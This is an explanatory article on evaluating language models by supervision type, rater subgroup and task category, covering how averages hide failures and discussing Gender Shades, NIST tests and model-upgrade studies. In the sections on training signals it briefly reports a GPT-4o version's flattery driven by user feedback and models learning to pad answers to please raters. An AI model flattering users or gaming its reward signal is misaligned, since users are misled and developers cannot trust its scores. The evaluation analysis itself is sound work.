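# Evaluating trained models by supervision type, rater subgroup and task category

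## What it means to split an evaluation into strata

Stratified evaluation, or disaggregated evaluation, means reporting a machine-learning system's test results separately for subsets of the test, each with its uncertainty, alongside the overall score. A stratum (plural strata) is the subset of results that share a label, such as "coding items" or "ratings by people over 50". A cell is a stratum defined by several labels at once, such as ratings by people over 50 on coding items. The overall score, or aggregate score, averages over every result, so it is a weighted mean of the stratum scores and can stay high even when the score for one stratum is low.

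The practice became widely known through tests of systems that analyse photographs of faces, where the strata were groups of people. The same reasoning applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on the leaderboards that rank these models, points out that global metrics often hide differences between subject areas, demographic groups and user intents. The three labels that matter most for a language model are the kind of supervision that taught the behaviour, the rater's group, and the kind of task.

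### How a language model learns after pretraining

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. This further training is called post-training and uses several kinds of signal.

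Training on demonstrations usually comes first. People, or increasingly other models, write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers token by token. This step, called instruction fine-tuning or supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. The demonstrations don't include examples of what the model should avoid.

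Preference data supply the contrast. A person reads two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that gives any output a score r, so that the scores reproduce the recorded choices. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two outputs have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time, and if A leads by 2 points, they should choose A about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert calls its reward signal a proxy at best, because the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model only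 approximates the people who supplied the choices.

With AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI developer Anthropic, a model revises its own answers using principles from a written list, and the developer fine-tunes on the revisions. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and these picks serve as preference data. AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and a frontier model's less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI-generated preference data. Careful collection and filtering can deal with much of the noise in human data, whereas a bias in the judging model recurs throughout the data set. In a more recent variant, a model grades each answer against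 a rubric, which is a checklist specific to that prompt.

Verifiable rewards come from a program instead of a judge. The program runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with the known one, and the result is the reward. Because this works only where a program can check the answer, developers use it mainly for mathematics and code. Another source of supervision is user feedback, the reactions people leave while using a released product.

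Developers combine these signals, and the mix has changed quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000. Tülu 3 (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million mostly synthetic demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 shifted the emphasis to verifiable rewards on reasoning problems and added preference-based reward models at the end. Several developers now train specialist models for different domains and merge them by training one student model to learn from them all. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

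"Supervision type" labels a behaviour rather than a whole model. The same chatbot may have learned its tone from human preferences and its arithmetic from a program that checks answers. Even a single behaviour often doesn't fit neatly under one label. In Tülu 3, for example, all three training stages contributed to mathematics, so anyone who gives it a single label has to say whether that label refers to the main training signal or the last one.

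### How a test produces a score

The vocabulary of testing is fairly settled, and Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines most of it. An item (the guide's word is "task") is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at an item is a trial, and testers often run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial. A suite is a collection of items that measure related abilities.

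A grader is whatever assigns the score. Code-based graders, such as unit tests or string matching, are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model-based graders apply a rubric or compare two outputs. They can score open-ended work, but their scores vary between runs and need calibration against human scores. Human graders are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. One trial can have several graders. In the guide's example of a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer, a program checks whether the refund went through, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. An agent could easily pass one check and fail the other.

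The aggregate score is usually the mean of the item scores, and a stratum score is the mean of only the results that carry the stratum's label. Evaluators need to define a success rate before splitting it, because the definition can change the result substantially. If an agent succeeds on 75% of trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials. Anthropic recommends measuring repeated success for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time, and measuring at least one success for tools where one is enough.

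### One test record with three labels

The raw material of a stratified evaluation is a file of records, one for each score. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Item | Write a short note declining a colleague's wedding invitation |
| Trial | 2 of 3 |
| Grader | Human rater 417 |
| Score | 1 (acceptable) |
| **Supervision type** | Human preferences |
| **Rater subgroup** | Over 50 |
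| **Task category** | Open chat |

The three labels come from different sources. Whoever writes the item assigns the task category. Raters report their own age, usually in a questionnaire. The supervision type comes from the developer's account of the training, and an outside tester without that account must guess it from the model's behaviour. When a program does the grading, the rater field is empty. If five people rate the same note, the file holds five records about one output, which are not five independent pieces of evidence about the model.

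Grouping the file by one label gives strata, and grouping it by two or three gives cells. The number of cells grows fast. Five supervision types, four age groups and six task categories make 120 cells, so a test with 2,400 records has an average of 20 in each. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of what developers and outsiders test for, identifies this growth as a central difficulty because nobody can cover every intersection of groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that success on age and on gender separately does not establish success on combinations of the two. It also recommends reporting cell sizes and uncertainty with every conclusion about a subgroup.

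How the records were selected also matters. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on finding expressions of grievance in text, draws its test sentences in three ways. A random sample shows how common grievance is. Sentences that a word list scores at 0.30 or more show how often its flags are correct, and sentences that it scores at 0.05 or less show what it misses. According to the paper, pooling the flagged and unflagged sentences in an arbitrary ratio produces a number that estimates no well-defined quantity. Many language model benchmarks are mixtures of this sort, with as many items in each category as their makers happened to collect.

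### Ablations, item-level analysis and audits

A stratified evaluation regroups a model's existing results by label. It requires little beyond the labels, but on its own it can only show that a weakness is associated with a label. It is easy to confuse with an ablation, in which the developer removes or changes one ingredient of the training, trains again, and compares the two models on the same test. An ablation can show what the ingredient caused, but the retraining takes a lot of compute. Lambert reports that single ablation runs in current research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

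Item-level analysis measures the success rate of each item within a stratum. Two items in the same category can have success rates of 90% and 50%, a difference that the category average hides. Some faults are visible only at this level. According to Anthropic, an item that a frontier model fails in every one of many trials is probably broken. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found instructions that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. A few such items could lower the average of a small stratum enough to make the model seem weak.

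A fairness audit is broader than a disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, deliberately avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed actors and responsibilities, one that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. A disaggregated evaluation could be one component of an audit. Stratified evaluation also has uses beyond fairness, and the strata need not be groups of people. For example, a developer might compare results on coding items and open chat to decide where to collect more training data.

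### Where the practice comes from

The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires clinical trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age. Face recognition researchers have split their results by pose, lighting and demographic group since the early 2000s. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought the practice to wide attention. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so they built a new one from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels, on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

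| Classifier | Accuracy, everyone | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

For Face++, the cells combining gender and skin type mattered more than the strata for either attribute alone. A split by gender alone gives an error rate of 21.3% on women, which is already high, but hides the gap between 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 6.0% for lighter-skinned women. A split by skin type alone would hide the fact that Face++ did best on darker-skinned men.

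Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether image quality explained the gap, since photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper. They repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose pictures were consistent in pose and lighting, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in this subset were on darker-skinned women. The subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the error rates of zero for that group are weak evidence, but the high error rate for darker-skinned women is based on many more faces. Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause, because skin tone might correlate with facial geometry or with styles of gender display that were rare in the training data, and none of the companies had disclosed what that data was.

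The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2019 with a much larger test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. They pointed out that the earlier, widely cited results were for gender classification, but people were using them to criticize face recognition, which is the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Poor results for a stratum on one task don't prove that results for it will be poor on another, even when both tasks use the same photographs.

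In NIST's face recognition results, the differences between groups depended heavily on the type of error. False positives, where the algorithm matches two different people, often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person, often varied by less than a factor of 3. A tester who looked only at false negatives would have missed most of the problem, and Grother and colleagues criticize most reports for doing this. The direction of the gap also varied by algorithm. False positive rates for East Asian faces were high with most algorithms but low with a number of algorithms from China. Some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives.

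By 2021 there were enough such studies for Barocas and colleagues to set out the choices that researchers make in designing them, often without saying so. One is which groups to compare, and whether to define them by a social category such as race or by something visible such as skin tone. Another is which data to use. Reusing an existing dataset is cheap, but it may include too few people from the groups in question. Collecting new data from volunteers gives the most control but costs the most. Researchers also choose the metric, as the NIST figures show, and how to compare the results between groups. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap can be reported as nine percentage points or as a factor of ten, and readers will react differently to the two.

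Other factors can affect any of these comparisons. In one analysis, NIST found more false negatives for Asian faces than for Black or white faces, but acknowledged that differences in the time between the paired photographs might explain the result. An evaluator can hold such a factor constant or vary it deliberately in every group, and both take planning. Barocas and colleagues therefore distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and account for every factor that could affect the result, from exploratory ones, which are meant to find gaps worth testing more closely. They consider most of the famous examples exploratory.

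They assume that the evaluator knows the right answers. They write that if the labels are wrong in ways nobody can trace, the results are meaningless however careful the design. The assumption is mostly safe for face recognition, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. In open chat with a language model, there is often no answer key, and the score is just one rater's opinion of the output.

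## How an average hides a failure

Even with a reliable answer key, an aggregate score can mislead because of how averages work. Suppose a test has K strata. If stratum k holds a share wₖ of the items and the model scores sₖ on it, the aggregate S is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where the shares add up to 1. A model that scores 80% on 600 coding items and 50% on 400 writing items gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%. The identity holds for any way of dividing the items, including the finest, where every item is its own stratum.

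Many different sets of stratum scores give the same S. A failing stratum may be too small to affect the total (dilution), or gains elsewhere may offset its losses (cancellation). An average can also rank two models in the wrong order (reversal, better known as Simpson's paradox).

### Dilution

Suppose 3% of a test's items concern drug interactions, and a new version of a model falls from 90% to 0% on them while its accuracy on the other items stays the same. The aggregate score falls by 0.03 × 90 = 2.7 points. Someone who sees the score go from 88.0% to 85.3% has little reason to suspect that the model has completely lost one ability. If the new version also gained 2.8 points on the other 97% of items, the aggregate wouldn't fall.

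It is possible to work out how bad a stratum could be, given only the aggregate and the stratum's share. The model's errors make up 1 − S of the test, and in the worst case they all fall in one stratum, so

sₖ ≥ 1 − (1 − S) / wₖ

A model that scores 90% overall must score at least 60% on a stratum that holds a quarter of the items, but it could score zero on one that holds a tenth or less.

### Cancellation

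If each stratum's share of the test stays the same between two versions of a model, the change in the aggregate score is the average of the changes in the strata, weighted by those shares. A gain of 6 points on one half of a test and a loss of 6 points on the other half leave the aggregate score unchanged.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If a prompt revision fixes 12 answers out of 100 and breaks 11, accuracy rises by one point, although 23 answers changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a paper on revising the prompts that developers give to language models, therefore reports "churn", the amount of change in either direction, along with the net difference.

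In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much an average score hides when one commercial model replaces another. Companies that build products on a vendor's model have to switch when the vendor retires it, and they typically choose a replacement by its benchmark scores. Xu and Wu compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which test whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. Each model answered every item 50 times with the same settings, for a total of 135,000 responses.

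The 50 trials give an estimate of each item's success rate. For Xu and Wu to count an item as reliably changed, its success rate had to move by at least 20 points, and the difference also had to be statistically significant, after a correction for the number of items tested. They then tried the procedure on data with no real change in it. For each item they pooled the 100 answers from two models, dealt them at random into two sets of 50, and ran the whole classification again. They did this 1,000 times. Under this permutation null, the 95th percentile of the share of "reliably changed" items was 0.0% for every benchmark and every upgrade, so luck in the trials is a poor explanation for what they found in the real data:

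| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
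| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has items that got better and items that got worse. In six of the nine comparisons, the aggregate score rose by up to 7.3 points, but between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items reliably regressed. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the IFBench score fell by 2 points even though about one prompt in ten improved.

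Running the test once would have missed more than half of these items. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions showed up as a change from right to wrong. Another 105 appeared unchanged, and 10 appeared to have improved.

SuperGPQA labels its questions by difficulty, so its results can be checked for declines that the overall score hides. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, overall accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on easy questions and 1.8 on medium ones, but fell by 1.0 on hard ones. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points, almost all of it from easy and medium questions, while accuracy on hard questions changed by 0.1 points.

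Military science is an example of dilution. Accuracy on the subject fell from 54.5% with GPT-5.4 to 27.0% with GPT-5.5, while the overall score rose. Only 4 of the 500 questions are on military science, so the fall lowered the overall score by just 0.2 points. Four questions are far too few to support a conclusion about the subject, and two of them could account for the entire drop.

How much of this counts as failure depends partly on the scoring rule. IFBench's official checking programs score every response twice, once strictly and once loosely, with some surface formatting corrected for the loose score. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. The gap between them widened from 5.1 to 9.0 points, so nearly all of the apparent regression came from failures to follow the required format exactly. Those failures matter to a company whose software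 parses the model's output, but much less to a person who reads it.

The study covers one vendor and three benchmarks, and their selection probably raises the figures. Xu and Wu screened eleven candidate benchmarks for items that at least one of the models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. They left out well-known tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, where at most 27% of the sampled items met this condition. An item that every model always gets right can't show a change, so the share of regressed items would likely be lower for work that the models already do reliably. But the 20-point threshold leaves out smaller changes, some of which are surely real.

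### Reversal

An average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Here are some invented results for two models that handled 1,000 tasks each:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Model B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Model A scores 10 points higher than model B on easy items and 10 points higher on hard items, but 38 points lower overall, because A was given mostly hard items and B mostly easy ones. Blyth named this reversal Simpson's paradox in 1972, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, according to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021).

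The best-known real case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. As *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recounts, the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination. But most of the departments the paper shows accepted women at a higher rate than men. Men and women had applied to different departments, and some departments accepted far fewer people than others.

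The gap between two aggregates splits exactly into a part due to the scores and a part due to the mix of items:

- Score part: for each stratum, take A's score minus B's score, multiply by the average of the two shares, and add up.
- Mix part: for each stratum, take A's share minus B's share, multiply by the average of the two scores, and add up.

In the invented example, the average share is 50% for both strata, so the score part is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = +10 points. The mix part is −0.8 × 85 + 0.8 × 25 = −48 points. They add up to the observed −38 points. A common remedy is to apply the same weights to both sides of the comparison. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* does this by weighting each Berkeley department by its total number of applicants. With equal weights for easy and hard items, model A scores 60% and model B 50%.

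When both models take the same fixed test, each stratum's share of the items is the same for both, so the mix part is zero. The gap between the aggregates is then a weighted sum of A's leads in the strata. If A leads in every stratum, every term is positive and A leads overall. Reversal therefore can't happen on an ordinary benchmark, where both models answer the same items and each item has the same weight for both.

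An evaluator can break this condition without noticing. If the score leaves out refusals and timeouts, each model is scored on a different set of items. Xu and Wu avoided this problem by counting refusals and unreadable answers as failures. Some metrics, such as precision, also break the condition. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, so it covers only the items that model flagged. If the counts in the table above were flags, model A would have higher precision on both kinds of item but lower precision overall, even though both models had read the same documents.

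Some papers use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compared models before and after training meant to reduce bias on one attribute, to test whether bias on other attributes got worse. The pooled results showed no such harm, but splitting them by context showed that bias on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability got significantly worse in ambiguous contexts. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but an effect that disappears in the pool without changing sign in every stratum is better described as dilution or cancellation. Both can happen on a fixed test, so they are the more common concern with benchmarks.

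True reversals occur in data from actual use, where nobody controls the mix of cases. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five AI coding agents. For four of the five agents, the merge rate was higher for pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 33.5 for Devin. But when all five agents were pooled, the merge rate was 53.8% with a credit and 79.8% without, which made human involvement seem harmful. The pooled result came mostly from OpenAI's Codex, which made 65% of all the pull requests, rarely credited anyone, and had a high merge rate anyway.

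Splitting the data by agent did not settle whether co-authors help. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's gap remained, but over half of its uncredited pull requests were explicit drafts, usually with a single commit (one saved set of changes). Among pull requests with several commits, the gap within repositories was 4.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 38 uncredited pull requests remained in this group, too few to rule out a moderate effect. A stratum score is an average over finer strata, so it can mislead for the same reasons as the aggregate.

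*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* points out that stratum scores are not always a better guide than the overall average. They can mislead when a model's own behaviour determines which stratum a case falls into. Suppose an evaluator splits support conversations into short and long ones. A model that resolves moderately difficult requests quickly will move them into the short stratum, where they lower that stratum's average, and leave only the hardest cases in the long one. It could score lower than another model in both strata while helping more customers.

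Different task mixes also don't guarantee a reversal. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests from the same collection. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, and the agents did these tasks in different proportions. For example, new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, and bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's. These differences make the overall rates suspect, but of 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task, only six were statistically significant, and in all six the agent with the higher overall rate won.

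### Benchmark Harmony

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes reporting a measure called Harmony alongside the average. Harmony runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark's subdomains.

Most benchmarks don't come with a usable list of subdomains, so the method finds them from the model's behaviour. It groups items for which the model predicts similar probabilities for the words of the answer, and it picks the number of groups, from 2 to 20, that separates them best. The next step is to measure the model's accuracy aᵢ in each group. With wᵢ for the group's share of the items, μ for the overall accuracy and k for the number of groups, the calculation is:

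Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Kᵢ is 1 for a group whose accuracy equals the overall average, and it falls towards 0 as the group's accuracy gets further from that average. The constant b sets how fast Kᵢ falls and depends on the typical spread between the groups. The last line is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the pᵢ are equal. Three groups of equal size with the same accuracy give a Harmony of 1. If their accuracies are 80%, 70% and 30%, Harmony is about 0.54.

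Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. Harmony differed a lot between benchmarks, and those with a low average also tended to vary more from model to model. The researchers then removed near-duplicate items to make the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The test was somewhat uneven because the method removed more items from benchmarks with low Harmony, up to half of them, and removing more items is more likely to change a score. However, they separately checked how sensitive the results were to the amount removed.

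Larger models were not consistently more even. Harmony fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose with size in Gemma and OLMo. In two OLMo 2 models that the researchers followed through pretraining, harmony dipped early and then rose steadily, but this growing evenness was barely visible in aggregate accuracy, which changed only slightly.

Harmony is harder to interpret than its definition suggests. It depends on the groups' sizes as well as their accuracies. If a model has the same accuracy in three groups, but one holds 90% of the items and the others 5% each, Harmony is only 0.36, even though the average matches every group's accuracy. It also adjusts to the spread between the groups, so accuracies of 72%, 70% and 62% give the same 0.54 as 80%, 70% and 30%. A low value is a reason to look at the group scores, but it can't replace them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe it as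 a complement to subdomain results.

### The case for aggregates

People have good reasons to keep using averages. Averages are more stable than stratum scores, because the chance selection of test items matters less with 500 items than with 20. They also make systems comparable. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) attributes their popularity partly to researchers' need to compare single numbers across the literature, and partly to the way machine learning trains models, by minimizing an average error with equal weight on every example. The paper criticizes this reliance on averages because average performance on a benchmark makes it hard to predict what a model will do outside it.

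The strongest argument for publishing an average is that a company can release only one version of its model as the default, and a table of twenty stratum scores seldom has the same version ahead in every row. Choosing a version means giving some rows more weight than others, and a published average at least makes the weights explicit. When one system leads in every row, any choice of weights puts it first. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Codex had the highest acceptance rate for pull requests overall, at 83%, and also in most types of task. A team that looked only at the overall figure would usually have made the same choice as one that checked each type of task.

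An average is a sound basis for a decision only if its weights match the intended use. If a share uₖ of a user's work falls in stratum k, the user's expected success rate is u₁s₁ + … + u_K s_K, and the benchmark's average can be wrong by as much as its shares differ from the user's. SuperGPQA's questions in Xu and Wu's sample were 31% easy, 41% medium and 28% hard, and on that mix Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 1.4 points. For someone whose questions were 80% hard, with the rest split evenly, the same stratum scores imply that Sol would lose by 0.3 points. The difference is small, but it changes which model is ahead. Choosing good weights requires some knowledge of how people use the system, which varies from user to user.

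Comparing models by their averages also means treating gains in one stratum as making up for losses in another. That is reasonable for a student who wants the most correct answers and doesn't much mind which ones. It is less reasonable for a company that has built a product around particular tasks, since its customers will notice the 5% of cases that stopped working more than the 8% that improved. Xu and Wu call aggregate scores a necessary but insufficient basis for switching models, which seems right for such a company.

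The assumption fails completely when a stratum must meet a minimum. In *Gender Shades*, the perfect accuracy of Microsoft's classifier on lighter-skinned men did not make up for its errors on darker-skinned women. A pharmacy chatbot that gives excellent advice on vitamins must still be right about drug interactions. A high enough aggregate score could guarantee the minimum, but for small strata the required score is unrealistic. If a stratum has 3% of the items, the aggregate must be at least 99.7% to guarantee 90% on that stratum.

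## Splitting results by the source of the training signal

Splitting results by supervision type can help a developer decide what to change in training when a stratum scores badly, because each kind of training signal has its own typical errors. This is harder than splitting by task or by rater, because a model's answer doesn't show which training data led to it.

### Supervision type and grader

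Supervision type is the signal that taught a behaviour, and the grader is whoever or whatever scores that behaviour in a test. The two are easy to confuse because the same kinds of people, models and programs do both jobs. A developer can train a medical chatbot on the preferences of crowd workers and have doctors grade it. Similarly, a coding agent may learn from unit tests and later have its work judged by the project's maintainers.

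When the grader resembles the training signal, the test measures how well the model learned that signal and doesn't reveal errors in the signal itself. Suppose crowd workers tend to prefer longer answers, and a model has learned from them to pad its answers. Other crowd workers will probably give the padded answers high scores too, while an expert may not.

Most of the experiments below test a reward model, because it learns directly from the labels. Each test item is a pair of answers, one known to be better, and the reward model passes if it scores that answer higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Test results are an imperfect guide to the quality of the language model that the developer trains next. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, the standard test, was not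 reliably accompanied by better scores on seven newer tests. They also cite studies in which RewardBench scores had a weak or even inverse relation to downstream results.

### The typical error of each signal

| Supervision type | What it measures | Typical error | Where the error should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | What a person or model would write | The writer's own mistakes, and no examples of what to avoid | Prompts unlike the demonstrations, and tasks beyond the writer's skill |
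| Human preferences | Which of two outputs a person liked better | Noise, and a liking for style over substance | Pairs where the wrong answer is better written, and answers the rater can't check |
| AI feedback | Which output a judging model favours | The same bias throughout the data | Subjective items, and outputs that resemble the judge's own |
| User feedback | How people reacted while using the product | Few clear reactions, and approval of whatever pleases | Requests the model should refuse, and users who are mistaken |
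| Verifiable rewards | Whether the output passes a program's check | Anything the check leaves out | Qualities such as readable code or sound reasoning behind a right answer |

The last column lists predictions, some with stronger evidence than others. For demonstrations, Lambert explains that fine-tuning makes a model reproduce features of text when the prompt resembles examples it has seen, and that preference training generalizes far better across domains.

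A preference for style is easier to measure. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, uses pairs of answers that differ slightly in content, such as by one word that introduces a factual error, and varies their style separately. In hard pairs, the wrong answer has the better style. An earlier Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly on 88.9% of easy pairs, 71.9% of normal pairs and 42.1% of hard pairs, the last of which is worse than guessing. Its training data mixed unfiltered human preferences with synthetic ones, so we can't tell from this result which of the two led it to favour style.

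According to Lambert, several studies found that language models are inconsistent as judges and prefer their own responses to those of other models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes that the quality of a model's comparisons also depends on its size and the number of examples in its prompt.

User feedback rewards answers that people enjoy, whether or not the answers are correct. This contributed to the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Errors from a verifiable reward are the easiest to predict, because the developer can read the program that assigns the reward and list what it doesn't check.

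### Provenance records and matched experiments

The easier way to assign a supervision type is to look up where the training data came from. A developer who keeps records of this can, for example, match the maths items to training data with automatically checked answers and the chat items to data with human preferences.

Records of where labels came from are often less clear than they seem. Liu and colleagues describe part of their collection of 40 million preference pairs as human-annotated. Annotators made the final decisions for that part, but they could use search engines and leading language models, and they checked code by telling a language model to run it. Language models had also drafted the guidelines for each pair and, for many objective questions, had already marked each response as correct or incorrect. The AI labels relied partly on human work too, since the judging models saw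 up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels before choosing. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by language models, regardless of whether people or models labelled them.

Training on a mixture of sources makes it even harder to attribute a result to one of them, because the same network learns from all the data. Preferences about chat, for example, can change how it answers maths questions. A source's share of the data is also a poor guide to its influence. In an experiment described below, correcting 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000 changed one stratum's score by 62 points.

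The more expensive way is to train matched models that differ only in the source of the signal, and then compare them in every stratum. This is an ablation with its results broken down by task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did it for six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two attempts
- demonstrations
- corrections of a poor attempt
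- scores for a general kind of situation and action
- comparisons between two such kinds

They simulated all six types of feedback from the same known reward in ten simulated environments, seven with robots and three with driving. They generated about 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type. They then trained a reward model on each type and an agent with each reward model, and repeated this with five random seeds.

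The two kinds of feedback about general situations usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming task. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. In Swimmer and Ant, a four-legged walker, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. The ranking of sources varied between environments, even with the same amount of feedback and the same training procedure. The design's weakness is that a program generated the feedback from the correct reward. Metz and colleagues added random errors, but real people also make systematic ones, such as favoring style, which the simulation leaves out.

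### When each source has its own tasks

A serious objection to splitting results by source is that source and task tend to coincide, because developers use each source where it is cheap or where it works. Programs, for example, supply rewards mainly for maths and code. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* describes an early experiment on AI feedback in which the reward model learned harmlessness from labels by a language model and helpfulness from labels by people. Comparing "AI-taught" with "human-taught" behaviour in that system would also mean comparing harmlessness with helpfulness.

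A simple model shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the score in a stratum is the sum of a task effect t and a source effect s. If AI feedback taught task 1 and people taught task 2, then

score₁ − score₂ = (t₁ − t₂) + (s_AI − s_human)

A difference of 10 points could mean that task 1 is 10 points easier and the sources are equally good. It could also mean that task 1 is 15 points easier and AI feedback lowers the score by 5 points. A larger test would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the source. To separate them, the developer would have to train another model, either with human labels on task 1 or with AI labels on task 2. If the source effect differs from task to task, as it did for Metz and colleagues, both models are necessary.

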